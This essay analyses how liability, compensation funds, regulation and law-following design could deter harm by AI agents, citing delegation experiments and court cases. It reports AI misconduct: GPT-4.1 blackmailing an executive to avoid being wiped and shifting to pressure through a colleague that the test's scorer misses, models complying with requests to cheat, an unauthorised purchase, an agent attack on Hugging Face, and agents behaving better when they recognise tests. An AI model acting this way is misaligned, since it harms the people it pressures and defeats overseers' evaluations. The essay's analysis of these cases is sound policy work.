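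Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When dictators delegated and the second player chose it, the dictators lost only 1.31 on average and the second player lost 3.96. The unfair split gave the dictator 4 points more than the fair one, so by Becker's condition the punishment was just large enough to deter dictators from choosing it directly, but far too small to deter them from delegating. Delegation was the most profitable choice. Dictators who delegated earned 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

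The two players together lost about as much whether or not the first one delegated, so delegating shifted punishment to the second player instead of removing it. Better tracing wouldn't have helped, because the punishers already knew who had delegated. A court or regulator that thought about blame as these students did could trace a chain of delegation perfectly and still punish the first agent lightly.

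The experiment also suggests a way to distinguish delegation meant to avoid punishment from ordinary delegation. Only 17% of dictators delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56% when somebody could. The 39-percentage-point gap is a rough estimate of how much delegation was meant to avoid punishment. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the punishers never became harsher towards those who delegated. A developer could run a similar comparison on an AI agent by giving it the same tasks with and without a penalty and counting how often it hands them to others.

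In another version, dictators could leave the choice to a die that gave the unfair split 40% of the time. They lost 2.98 points when the die gave the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. Using the die shifted some blame, but less than delegating to a person did. Operators may therefore be able to shift more blame to an AI agent if people see it as more like the second player than the die.

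Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011) reports that even an intermediary with no real choice can reduce punishment. In his experiment, as Bartling and Fischbacher describe it, a dictator could either keep $10 instead of sharing it with a poorer player, or take the money from an intermediary who would otherwise have shared it. Taking all $10 left the intermediary with nothing to share, yet an observer who could punish only the dictator punished this less than simply keeping the money. Participants played all four roles.

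But an intermediary who only announces a decision may increase the punishment. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott found that recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more when a spokesperson announced an unfair split, apparently because of how the spokesperson delivered the news.

### Intermediaries that seldom refuse

Delegation can also make people more willing to start a dishonest act. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people requested more cheating when they could get a machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. In the main task, each of ten private die rolls paid one to six cents depending on the number reported, so overstating a roll earned more.

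In the first study, with 597 participants, about 95% were honest when they themselves reported the rolls. The share fell to about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and to about 50% when they chose the data that trained it. When they only had to set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, about 15% asked for honest reports. The task carried no penalty for cheating. Köbis and colleagues think that a vague instruction makes cheating easier because people don't have to see themselves as dishonest.

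When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they requested cheating about a quarter of the time, with no clear difference between instructions for people and for AI models. When asked to cheat fully, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, although they earned more by complying. Adding an explicit ban to the user's instruction reduced the models' compliance more than any other warning, but usually didn't eliminate it.

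These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But refusal rates this low would remove most of the risk an agent takes by using an intermediary. If the freelancer in the earlier example were a model that refused 2% of the time, the first agent would gain about 157 on average from compliance and lose 24 from refusals, even if every refusal led to a report.

People can also choose intermediaries who are willing to act selfishly for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people tended to choose agents who would give the least money away. But delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. The paper's own experiment found a benefit from delegation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

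### When GPT-4.1 turned to an ally

An AI agent can also recruit intermediaries itself. Thomson built Prism, a team of AI agents that investigates tests of AI models by changing parts of the tests and comparing the results. Prism examined the blackmail scenario described earlier, in which an agent can threaten to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from having it wiped. The agent was GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

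In one experiment, Prism removed three cues from the prompt: praise for working independently, an instruction not to wait for confirmation, and advice to consider what the model's situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. In another, Prism told the model that an oversight team would review its written reasoning, which the original prompt described as secret. Each experiment had its own comparison runs with the original prompt.

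| Share of runs | Original prompt (50 runs) | Three cues removed (50 runs) | Original prompt (80 runs) | Reasoning reviewed (80 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the affair as leverage in any way | 96% | 90% | 94% | 86% |
| Pressured the executive directly | 74% | 26% | 81% | 55% |
| Counted as blackmail by the test's scorer | 78% | 26% | 85% | 60% |

GPT-4.1 used the affair nearly as often after each change, and the small decreases weren't statistically significant. But it put much less pressure on the executive directly and more through other people. In one run, it told a colleague to pressure him by exploiting the risk to his marriage and career.

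The test's built-in scorer missed this because it counts only threats the model sends to the executive. In a separate set of 120 runs, it flagged all 72 in which the model pressured him directly and none of the 39 in which the model worked only through others. If a developer used this scorer to penalise blackmail during training, p would be close to zero for indirect blackmail. The model could get a better score by recruiting an ally than by blackmailing the executive directly, and the developer might believe the problem had gone away.

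It is less clear that GPT-4.1 was trying to avoid blame. In the experiment with reviewed reasoning, the model became less direct when it expected an audience, which supports that interpretation. However, an earlier analysis with 40 runs per version had found no significant shift. The three cues also did not mention being watched, and two of them encouraged the model to act alone. Without the cues, it may have turned to colleagues for the same reason an ordinary assistant would.

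The results come from one scenario and one model, and AI models did most of the labelling. The category of working through others also included reporting the affair to the company's security director or chief executive, which many people would call whistleblowing. Claude Opus 4.6 never used the affair as leverage in these tests.

Agents have also worked through others in less scripted settings. One approached a human maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and another handed out assignments during the attack on Hugging Face. Both agents sought help with a harmful task, but neither case shows that they did so to escape blame.

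### How the law gets back to the first actor

Criminal law treats a person who uses an unknowing intermediary as if they had committed the crime alone. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine for the baby. The nurse put it aside, but a small child found it and gave it to the baby, who died. The jury convicted the mother of murder. Lawyers call people like the nurse and the child innocent agents.

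A person gains no protection by using an AI agent in the same way. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that a user's guilt depends on the user's own act and intent, however much the AI helps. The doctrine works less well when the AI agent is the one acting through someone else. If the hotel's agent deceives the freelancer without its operator's knowledge, Abbott and Sarch call this a Hard AI Crime, although the operator might still owe damages.

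A knowing intermediary can break the causal chain between the first actor and the harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier hadn't caused the death, because the other man had made a free and informed decision. Injury law, which concerns compensation, is often stricter with the first actor. A caretaker who carelessly leaves a building unlocked may be liable for a theft, because locking the door was meant to prevent theft.

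As long as the law treats an AI agent as a tool, its decisions shouldn't break the chain of causation in this way. This could change if agents gained legal standing, as in the proposal for A-corps, companies that AI agents would run. An operator whose agent hired an A-corp could argue that the A-corp's own free decision broke the chain. A reform meant to make agents easier to penalise could therefore also help other agents and their operators shift blame.

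In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disagrees with some lawyers' argument that an AI system's unpredictability breaks the chain of causation. He compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts already deal with uncertainty about how treatment affected a patient, and concludes that the law needs specific refinements, not a new system.

If an intermediary knowingly commits the crime, the first actor can still be guilty of helping or encouraging it. This is called complicity, and American law generally requires that the first actor acted in order to make the crime succeed. Just Security contrasts two cases to show why knowledge is usually not enough. Prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given these pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Staff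 at the classified advertising site Backpage, by contrast, had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting them past the site's own checks. Two executives pleaded guilty and courts convicted three more, under a law that also required proof of intent.

An AI service that carries out ordinary tasks for everyone is closer to FedEx. It will rarely count as an accomplice, so complicity law gives it little reason to ask what a task is for. GPT-4.1's message to its colleague, by contrast, would be strong evidence of purpose if a person had written it, but no court can convict the model, and its operator had no such purpose.

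Operators can be liable for their agents with much less proof of anyone's intent. Gabison and Xian explain that under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm its workers do within the scope of their jobs, if it controls their work closely enough. This rule does not cover independent contractors, so an operator has a reason to send risky tasks to an outside service instead of its own agent. If the operator's agent chooses other agents for parts of a task, Gabison and Xian expect courts to ask whether the operator supervised its own agent carefully. A careless operator could therefore be liable even if it did not intend the harm or know about it.

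American companies can also be criminally liable for what their employees do. *New York Central* (1909) established this for acts within the scope of employment that the employee intended, at least partly, to benefit the company. If courts extended the rule to AI agents, it could cover false reviews that help the hotel. It would be harder to apply to blackmail if the agent's only aim was to avoid being wiped.

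### Would tracing every instruction burden honest delegation?

A simpler rule would hold whoever gives an instruction liable for what others do to carry it out, however long the chain of delegation. But if liability depended on the instruction's wording, people would have a reason to be vague. Most participants who used the dial in the die-roll study asked for cheating without writing anything dishonest. Liability based on the result avoids this problem, but it also covers honest operators who delegate because they can't specify every step.

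The burden on these operators depends on how the regulator sets the penalty. Suppose an operator delegates a task that is worth 2 to it and has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing 5,000 of harm. If the operator pays for that harm, each task costs it 0.50 on average, so it keeps delegating. Now suppose the regulator multiplies every penalty by 4.2 because it can trace only 24% of harms through chains of four. An operator that keeps full records can be traced every time, so it would pay 2.10 per task on average and stop delegating, even though it is the easiest operator to hold responsible.

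The regulator could avoid this by multiplying the penalty only when records are missing, which fits Polinsky and Shavell's rule for punitive damages. An operator would then save money by keeping records, even if nobody required them. Records could also make harm much easier to trace. If they raised the chance of tracing each link from 0.7 to 0.95, the penalty required for a chain of four links would fall from 4.2 to 1.2 times the penalty for acting directly.

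Recording the tasks that agents delegate is usually much cheaper than having a human approve them. Suppose an operator's agents delegate 100,000 tasks a year. At 0.05 each, automatic records would cost 5,000 a year, while human approval at 5 each would cost 500,000. If each measure prevented harm worth 20,000 a year, only the records would be worth their cost. But records can expose private information about a law firm's clients or a hospital's patients, and a full archive may be too much to require of someone whose assistant books restaurant tables.

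Commercial services need a narrower duty. If a delivery company were responsible for everything its customers sent, it would have to open every parcel. A law could instead excuse a service that can name the customer who gave the instruction, unless the service knowingly helped with the harm. A service that accepted anonymous instructions would bear the penalty itself. Each party in a chain would then have a reason to know who instructed it, and agent identifiers could make this easier.

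A chain can still lead to a party with no money and no records. If investigators can trace each of three links 95% of the time and the fourth only 5% of the time, they have about a 4% chance of reaching the first agent. The last party they can reach may have been careless in dealing with somebody it couldn't identify, or it may be as innocent as the nurse.

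## What can be done when harms cannot be traced to an agent?

Even when investigators cannot trace a harm to a particular agent, they may know which company was running the agent responsible. A fund can pay victims regardless of who was at fault, and a regulator can check agents before they do any harm.

In the example of the agent that secretly used other firms' servers, the chances of noticing, tracing, proving and collecting were 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the probability of sanction, p, was 0.04. Each alternative makes some of these steps easier or unnecessary.

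| Alternative | Noticing | Tracing | Proof | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the company | Still needed | To the company only | No need to prove fault | Still needed |
| A shifted burden of proof | Still needed | Sometimes easier | Easier | Still needed |
| A compensation fund | Still needed | Only to some AI agent | No need to prove fault | From the fund |
| Rules and audits | Of the breach, not the harm | Rarely needed | Easier | Still needed |
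| Agents built to obey the law | Needed only if the agent disobeys | Same | Same | Same |

### Making the company pay regardless of fault

Under strict liability, an operator or developer pays for the harm its agents cause, no matter how careful it was. The victim must show that the company's agents caused the harm, but need not show which agent did it or that the company did anything wrong.

Suppose investigators can trace 40% of the harms they notice to a company, compared with 20% to an agent. Suppose they can also prove 80% of those cases instead of 50%, because they no longer have to show carelessness. In the server example, p then rises from 0.04 to about 0.13, and the penalty needed to deter the act falls from 2,500,000 to about 780,000.

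Strict liability can also encourage companies to look for risks. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the attack on Hugging Face, points out that under a negligence rule, evidence of a risk can later count against the company that gathered it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has a flaw that will cause 1,000,000 in damage. A test for the flaw costs 20,000 and a repair costs 50,000. If every harm leads to a claim, a strictly liable developer expects to lose 100,000 without the test and 25,000 with it, so it runs the test. If courts hold developers liable only for ignoring flaws they knew about, the developer saves money by not testing. Strict liability has less of an advantage if courts treat a failure to test as negligent.

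But strict liability doesn't help anyone notice a harm. With p at 0.13, the untested flaw would cost the developer only about 13,000 on average, so the developer would skip the test unless courts multiplied the damages to make up for the cases they miss. Strict liability also fails if the operator is a shell company with no assets or an anonymous person running a freely available model.

Another drawback is that a company may pay for all the harm its agents do but receive only part of the benefit. If an agent's research is worth 100 to society, earns its developer 20 and causes 40 in harm on average, society gains 60. A strictly liable developer would lose 20 and stop the research. Herbosch lists benefits to outsiders as one of the few features that distinguish AI from ordinary products.

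American courts may not adopt strict liability for AI makers without new legislation. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to impose it if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would partly get around courts' reluctance because they generally hold makers liable for such defects even if the makers took every care.

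The record of self-driving cars suggests that companies can escape liability for a long time. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds that the cars' makers avoided liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash. Courts had often blamed the human driver for not intervening. Blaming the user should be a weaker defence for AI agents, since companies sell them as able to work without supervision.

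### Should companies face criminal penalties?

The Hugging Face attack also showed that tracing a harm isn't enough to prove a case, because somebody has to bring the case. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI but partnered with it to repair the damage. This made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, and Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately. But if victims routinely settle on friendly terms, a company can expect to pay little even for harms that everybody knows it caused.

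A prosecutor can act when the victim won't. Slabe argues that the attack would have been a series of crimes if people had carried it out, but that no existing offence squarely fits a company whose AI agents did. English and American law both attribute a crime to a company through a human with a guilty mind. State attorneys general have had to rely on other laws, and in August Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection statutes.

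Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on a 2023 British law. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The new offence would require prosecutors to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. "Deployed" would include internal use, which matters because most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in laboratories' own tests. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

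This offence would make proof easier because prosecutors wouldn't have to determine what an AI agent intended, and the company would have to produce the evidence about its own precautions. The forum post's proposal would instead treat the agent's acts as the company's own, and a court would judge whether the agent had the required intent. That would be hard to apply because concepts such as intent don't transfer straightforwardly to AI systems, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains.

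Several commenters on the post oppose criminal liability altogether. One says that if his dog bites somebody, he should pay the medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. Another argues that if a human employee had attacked Hugging Face, prosecutors would have been very unlikely to charge OpenAI. The reply is that prosecutors could have charged the employee, who would also have lost access to OpenAI's computers, whereas with an AI agent there is no employee to deter.

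Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability. Convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express, and could discourage useful work. This seems right for crimes that carry serious stigma, but it doesn't rule out making a careful company pay damages. Slabe expects the proposed offence to produce few convictions but hopes it will change how companies behave. That will happen only if companies believe prosecutors will act when precautions are poor.

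Another commenter proposes banning the model behind the harm. Nobody could run it or its close relatives for a set period, and its developer would have to show that it had become safer before anyone could use it again. Investigators would need to identify only the model, not the instance that did the harm, and the developer would lose the profits from it. However, businesses that had built products on the model would also lose profits, even if they had nothing to do with the harm.

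### Who has to produce the evidence?

A victim of an AI agent usually lacks the records needed to prove a case, while the company has them. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke mandatory safety rules or malfunctioned in an obvious way.

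Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such defects. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

The Directive also makes some harms easier to trace. If a victim can't identify a manufacturer or importer established in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't answer within a month becomes liable. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. This gives sellers a reason to know where their software came from.

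However, Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under the Directive, because it is a company. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, whose developers are often the hardest to find.

The drawback of presumptions is that they can also penalize companies that did nothing wrong. If they raise the chance of proof in the server example from 0.5 to 0.8, p rises from 0.04 to 0.064, and the penalty needed to stop the act falls from 2,500,000 to about 1,560,000. But if they also create a 0.01 chance of a penalty for a company whose agent did no harm, misbehaving raises the company's chance of a penalty by only 0.054. The penalty needed is then about 1,850,000, which is still lower than without the presumptions.

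California has made a smaller change. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which lawyers usually call AB 316 after the bill that created it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 78 votes to none. The bill became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes the ban on this defence as narrow but targeted.

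AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create a new ground for liability. The victim still has to find the right company and prove the rest of the case. The company can still present evidence about causation, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. A developer that can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself may therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, which is nearly the same argument. The law will matter most where a company could clearly have foreseen the danger and would otherwise have blamed its software.

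Haykel goes further, suggesting that courts presume the developer liable if a victim shows that an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice and that this led to the injury. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had met the standards or, where none existed, that it had used reasonable safeguards. He argues that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than users because they control the agent's design and training. However, the industry has few settled standards for a court to apply.

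Courts can sometimes reasonably infer fault from the event itself, without the company's records. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. The same inference works when an agent empties a customer's bank account, but not when it is unclear whether an agent raised prices.

### Paying victims from a common fund

A no-fault compensation fund collects money from the industry and pays anyone who shows they suffered a kind of harm it covers, so victims do not have to identify a culprit. The precedents Haykel cites include the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s.

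Such a fund can be the only realistic help for someone whose losses were caused by an agent that no longer exists and was run by a company nobody can identify. The European Directive lets member states use funds in similar cases, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists.

A fund still can't pay for harms that nobody notices. Its administrators must also decide whether an AI agent was involved, which is harder than establishing that somebody received a vaccine, because a stolen database looks much the same whether the thief was a person or an agent. But a fund gives victims a reason to report harms they can't trace. Those reports could improve the poor estimates of how many harms agents cause, though administrators would have to weed out false claims.

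The main weakness is that a fund deters very little if everyone contributes equally. Suppose 100 operators share the cost of all claims equally, and one of them gains 100,000 from a scheme that does 1,000,000 of damage. Its contribution rises by only 10,000, so the scheme is still profitable. Haykel warns that companies may underinvest in safety if they know a collective fund will pay.

If the fund is voluntary, the safest companies may also leave. Suppose four developers' agents cause expected losses of 10, 20, 30 and 100 million a year. If they contribute equally, each pays 40 million, more than the first three would pay for their own losses. If those three leave, the fourth has to pay its 100 million alone, and the fund no longer spreads the cost.

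Contributions that rise with risk would solve both problems, but the administrators would have to measure that risk. They could base contributions on each operator's past claims, which requires tracing the harms, or on inspections of how it runs its agents. Haykel notes that there isn't yet enough data on AI agents' failures to set contributions reliably. He suggests a federal incident-reporting programme to collect it, and small trials with, for example, financial agents, whose harms are easier to define.

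A fund can also preserve some deterrence by recovering money from culprits later. The American fund for oil spills pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then seeks repayment from the polluter. A similar fund for AI agents would give investigators more time without making victims wait, but it would deter only the companies that investigators eventually found.

### When should a regulator act before the harm?

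A regulator that checks how companies run their agents doesn't need to trace a harm, because the inspector already knows whose system they are examining. Suppose a regulator inspects a fifth of all operators each year and finds 80% of the breaches among those it inspects. An operator that skips a required control then has a 16% chance of being fined each year, assuming the regulator can always prove the breach and collect the fine. If the control costs 30,000 a year, a fine of just over 187,500 makes skipping it more expensive on average than complying.

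Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983; journal article 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether society should rely on liability or regulation.

- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability is better when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, since it leaves them to choose the precautions. Developers do know more about their agents, but not always enough. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard that was supposed to prevent such purchases. A regulator may also learn from incidents at many companies.
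- **Ability to pay.** Regulation is better when companies can't pay for the harm they might do. This applies to small operators and shell companies, and to even the largest developer in a catastrophe.
- **The chance of escaping a claim.** Regulation is better when companies can often avoid being sued. This is the clearest argument for regulating AI agents, whose harms may go unnoticed or untraced.
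- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend money only when somebody brings a case, while a regulator may have to check agents that would never have caused trouble. Checking 10,000 operators at 5,000 each costs 50 million a year. The same money would pay for 100 lawsuits costing 500,000 each.

The second and third considerations favour regulation of AI agents, the fourth favours liability in most ordinary uses, and the first is mixed. An assistant that books restaurant tables does not need a licence. An agent that controls a hospital's network is a much better candidate for licensing, because its operator may be unable to pay for a serious failure and an inspection costs little by comparison.

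Regulation and liability can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. For example, suppose a basic control costs each operator 3,000 and prevents 10,000 of expected harm. A stronger control costs another 30,000 and prevents a further 5,000 of harm at an ordinary operator and 400,000 at a dangerous one, but the regulator can't tell which operators are dangerous.

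With p at 0.1, adopting the basic control reduces an operator's expected liability by only 1,000, so no operator adopts it. The regulator can require the basic control, but requiring the stronger one would waste 25,000 at every ordinary operator. If the regulator requires only the basic control and courts also impose liability, the dangerous operator can spend 30,000 on the stronger control and expect to save 40,000 in liability. Each operator then takes the right precautions. A charge for creating a risk could also fill part of the gap that liability leaves. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) recommends using liability fully first and a tax only to make up for claims that nobody brings.

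Some lawmakers would instead protect companies from liability if they accept audits. Haykel describes a 2025 California bill, SB 813, under which private organisations would certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The certifiers would depend on developers for their income, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit could also be out of date within weeks or months. If an audit missed a danger, the victims would have lost much of their ability to sue.

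Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) make a serious argument for such protection in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. When courts make mistakes, even a careful company can't predict what it will owe, which discourages useful activity. They conclude that meeting a safety standard should sometimes rule out lawsuits completely. But their argument depends on regulators knowing what a safe company looks like, and the standards for AI agents are still immature. A better compromise among those Haykel considers would protect a certified developer only from claims by its customers, so outsiders, who never agreed to the risk, could still sue.

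### Agents that obey the law when nobody is watching

All these measures try to change what somebody stands to lose from a harmful act. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes building agents that refuse to break important laws, even when a user orders them to and nobody would find out. Becker's offender resembles the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1897, who cares about the law only because of what the courts may do to him. Obeying the law would be one of a law-following agent's basic motives, so a low p wouldn't tempt it to break the law.

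Earlier scholars often imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws, reason about them and look up changes. They would require agents to follow the law especially in high-stakes settings such as government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from later claims. A human official can refuse an illegal order, and a government staffed by agents that would not refuse would be easier to abuse.

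The idea extends a familiar rule that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts O'Keefe and colleagues' argument that this rule exists partly to stop principals from profiting by pushing harm onto outsiders.

Relying on agents to want to obey the law is difficult because penalties were supposed to help with agents whose motives we can't trust. If developers could reliably make an agent want to obey the law, they would have much less need to deter it. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves expect that agents won't follow the law by default. Training can also teach an agent to appear law-abiding only when it expects someone to check.

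In the tests with Penny, the purchasing assistant, most models obeyed a bare legal command, but under a deadline most of them usually broke the rule, even when told to follow all laws. The agents had just read the rule in these simple tests, so they might do worse when they have to find the relevant law themselves.

Making agents more law-abiding is useful even if they still break the law sometimes, because penalties can back it up. Suppose agents have 1,000 profitable opportunities to break the law each year, and investigators can fully examine 20 violations. If the agents take every opportunity, investigators examine 2% of the violations. If the agents refuse 95% of the time, only 50 violations remain, and investigators can examine 40% of them, provided they notice them. Penalties on the remaining violations would therefore be more effective.

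Penalties on developers could also give them a reason to build such agents. An examiner can run thousands of copies of an agent through tests that offer a profit for breaking the law, and fine the developer if too many accept. The examiner doesn't have to find a real victim or trace a real harm. However, an agent may recognise the tests and behave better than it would at work, which would make the results less reliable. Some scholars work on both approaches, including Arbel and Salib, who proposed A-corps and also co-wrote *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

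An agent that obeyed every law could still do serious harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that many agents together could learn to get around rules written to stop people from manipulating markets. A pricing agent that learns to keep prices high without any agreement with competitors may break no law. Legislators would have to prohibit this conduct before a law-following agent would change its prices.
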